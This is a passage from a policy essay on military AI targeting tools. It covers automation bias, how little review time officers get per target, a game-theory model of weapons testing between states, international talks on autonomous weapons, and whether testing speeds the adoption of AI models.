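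Studies of students in flight simulators may not show how intelligence officers would behave in a headquarters. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Hegseth's plan to give AI models to three million staff runs this risk, since a short course may teach many of them just enough to trust AI too much.

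The evidence on automation bias is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions by public officials, one of them with civil servants, and reported in 2023 that people did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The bias therefore seems to depend on the task, the user and the design of the system. Nobody has published an experiment on officers who use Maven, so the size of the bias among them is unknown.

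A fast tempo weakens review even if officers have no bias. American doctrine requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour with Maven. A cell of twenty people working at that rate would have 72 seconds of staff time for each target.

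Suppose a reviewer who spends t minutes checking a wrong target has a 1 − e^(−t/10) chance of spotting the error, where e is about 2.72. A ten-minute review would then catch it 63 percent of the time. Suppose also that 10 of every 1,000 targets are wrong.

| Staff time per target | Chance of catching a wrong one | Wrong targets that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 95% | 0.5 |
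| 14 minutes | 75% | 2.5 |
| 72 seconds | 11% | 8.9 |
| 20 seconds | 3% | 9.7 |

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and a good display of recent satellite pictures could shorten the time a reviewer needs. But with less than a minute or two, a reviewer catches almost nothing. Israeli officers reportedly spent twenty seconds on each entry from Lavender.

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all rely on the same information. Two officers who each have a 75 percent chance of catching an error would both miss one error in sixteen if they worked independently. If both trust the same out-of-date database, as the officers who planned the Minab strike did, the second may miss everything the first missed.

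### International limits

States could escape the testing game by agreeing to test. If two states play it repeatedly, each can test as long as the other does and stop for good if the other skips. Let w be the value a state puts on the next round compared with this one. Always testing is worth 3/(1 − w). Skipping brings 4 now and 2 in every later round, for a total of 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Testing is at least as good as skipping if w is 0.5 or more.

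This works only if each side can see what the other did. If a state takes two rounds to discover that its rival has skipped testing, the rival collects 4 twice, and w must be at least about 0.71. States can count missile silos by satellite, but no outsider can tell whether an army has tested its targeting software.

Current international talks focus on human control more than testing. The main talks take place in Geneva under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. A group of government experts had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a result. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force by December of that year. In 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia,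 Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States joined the opponents of a similar resolution in 2025.

Disagreement over definitions is one obstacle. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one influential proposal covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which would exclude almost everything now in use. Critics say the American definition is so broad that it could cover naval mines. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" has left a gap in the Pentagon's own policy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also note that policymakers may resist limits on their own forces for fear of losing an advantage, the same incentive as in the testing game.

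Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but did not describe them, while the Chinese account stressed that AI must always remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included that commitment.

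Even in writing, Bessent's version would only promise to keep a person involved in the decision. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds would meet that standard, and each state could still field software it has not tested. Exchanging accident reports or test methods would come closer to what Danzig recommended and would not require either side to reveal how capable its systems are.

### Does testing speed adoption?

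Many critics of the Pentagon's policy reject the testing game's assumption that a state gains an advantage by skipping tests. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators refuse tools they do not trust, so an army that skips testing ends up with software nobody uses. The Pentagon also argued, in its own 2022 plan, that responsible practices would build trust and so speed adoption, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

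Troops reject weapons they have seen fail, as American submariners did with the magnetic exploder and many infantrymen did with the M16. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey similarly found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

Users seldom see which targets a system has got wrong, so Maven and Lavender could stay in heavy use despite their errors. Users' distrust is therefore a weaker penalty for skipping tests on this kind of software than on rifles and drones, even though the software needs testing most.

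Purchasing records offer better support for the critics. The title of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) includes the claim that requiring mature technologies could allow faster delivery. In a separate review of test practices, GAO noted that Pentagon programmes blame some of their delays on problems found in testing. But those faults exist before the test, and the army would otherwise discover them later, when they cost more to repair.

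How far testing speeds adoption also depends on how long the model lasts. Suppose 30 percent of staff would use an untested model and 90 percent a tested one. The table gives total use over the model's life, where 1 is one month of use by the whole staff.

| Time until a newer model replaces it | No test | Three-month test | Two-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
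| 4 months | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

A three-month test is worthwhile for a model that lasts a year but not for one that lasts four months. Companies now release new models every few months, so Hegseth has a fair reason to object to the old testing schedule. With a two-week test, though, the tested model comes out ahead in every row.

A two-week test would fit inside Hegseth's 30 days. Most of the waiting comes from approval to put a system on a government network, which can take 12 to 18 months. None of the department's decision-makers in a mid-2026 survey reported getting approval in under six months. The approval process mainly checks whether the software would endanger the network, not whether its answers are right. Kane and Chaudhry propose speeding it up with provisional approvals and keeping a separate accuracy test that no official could waive.
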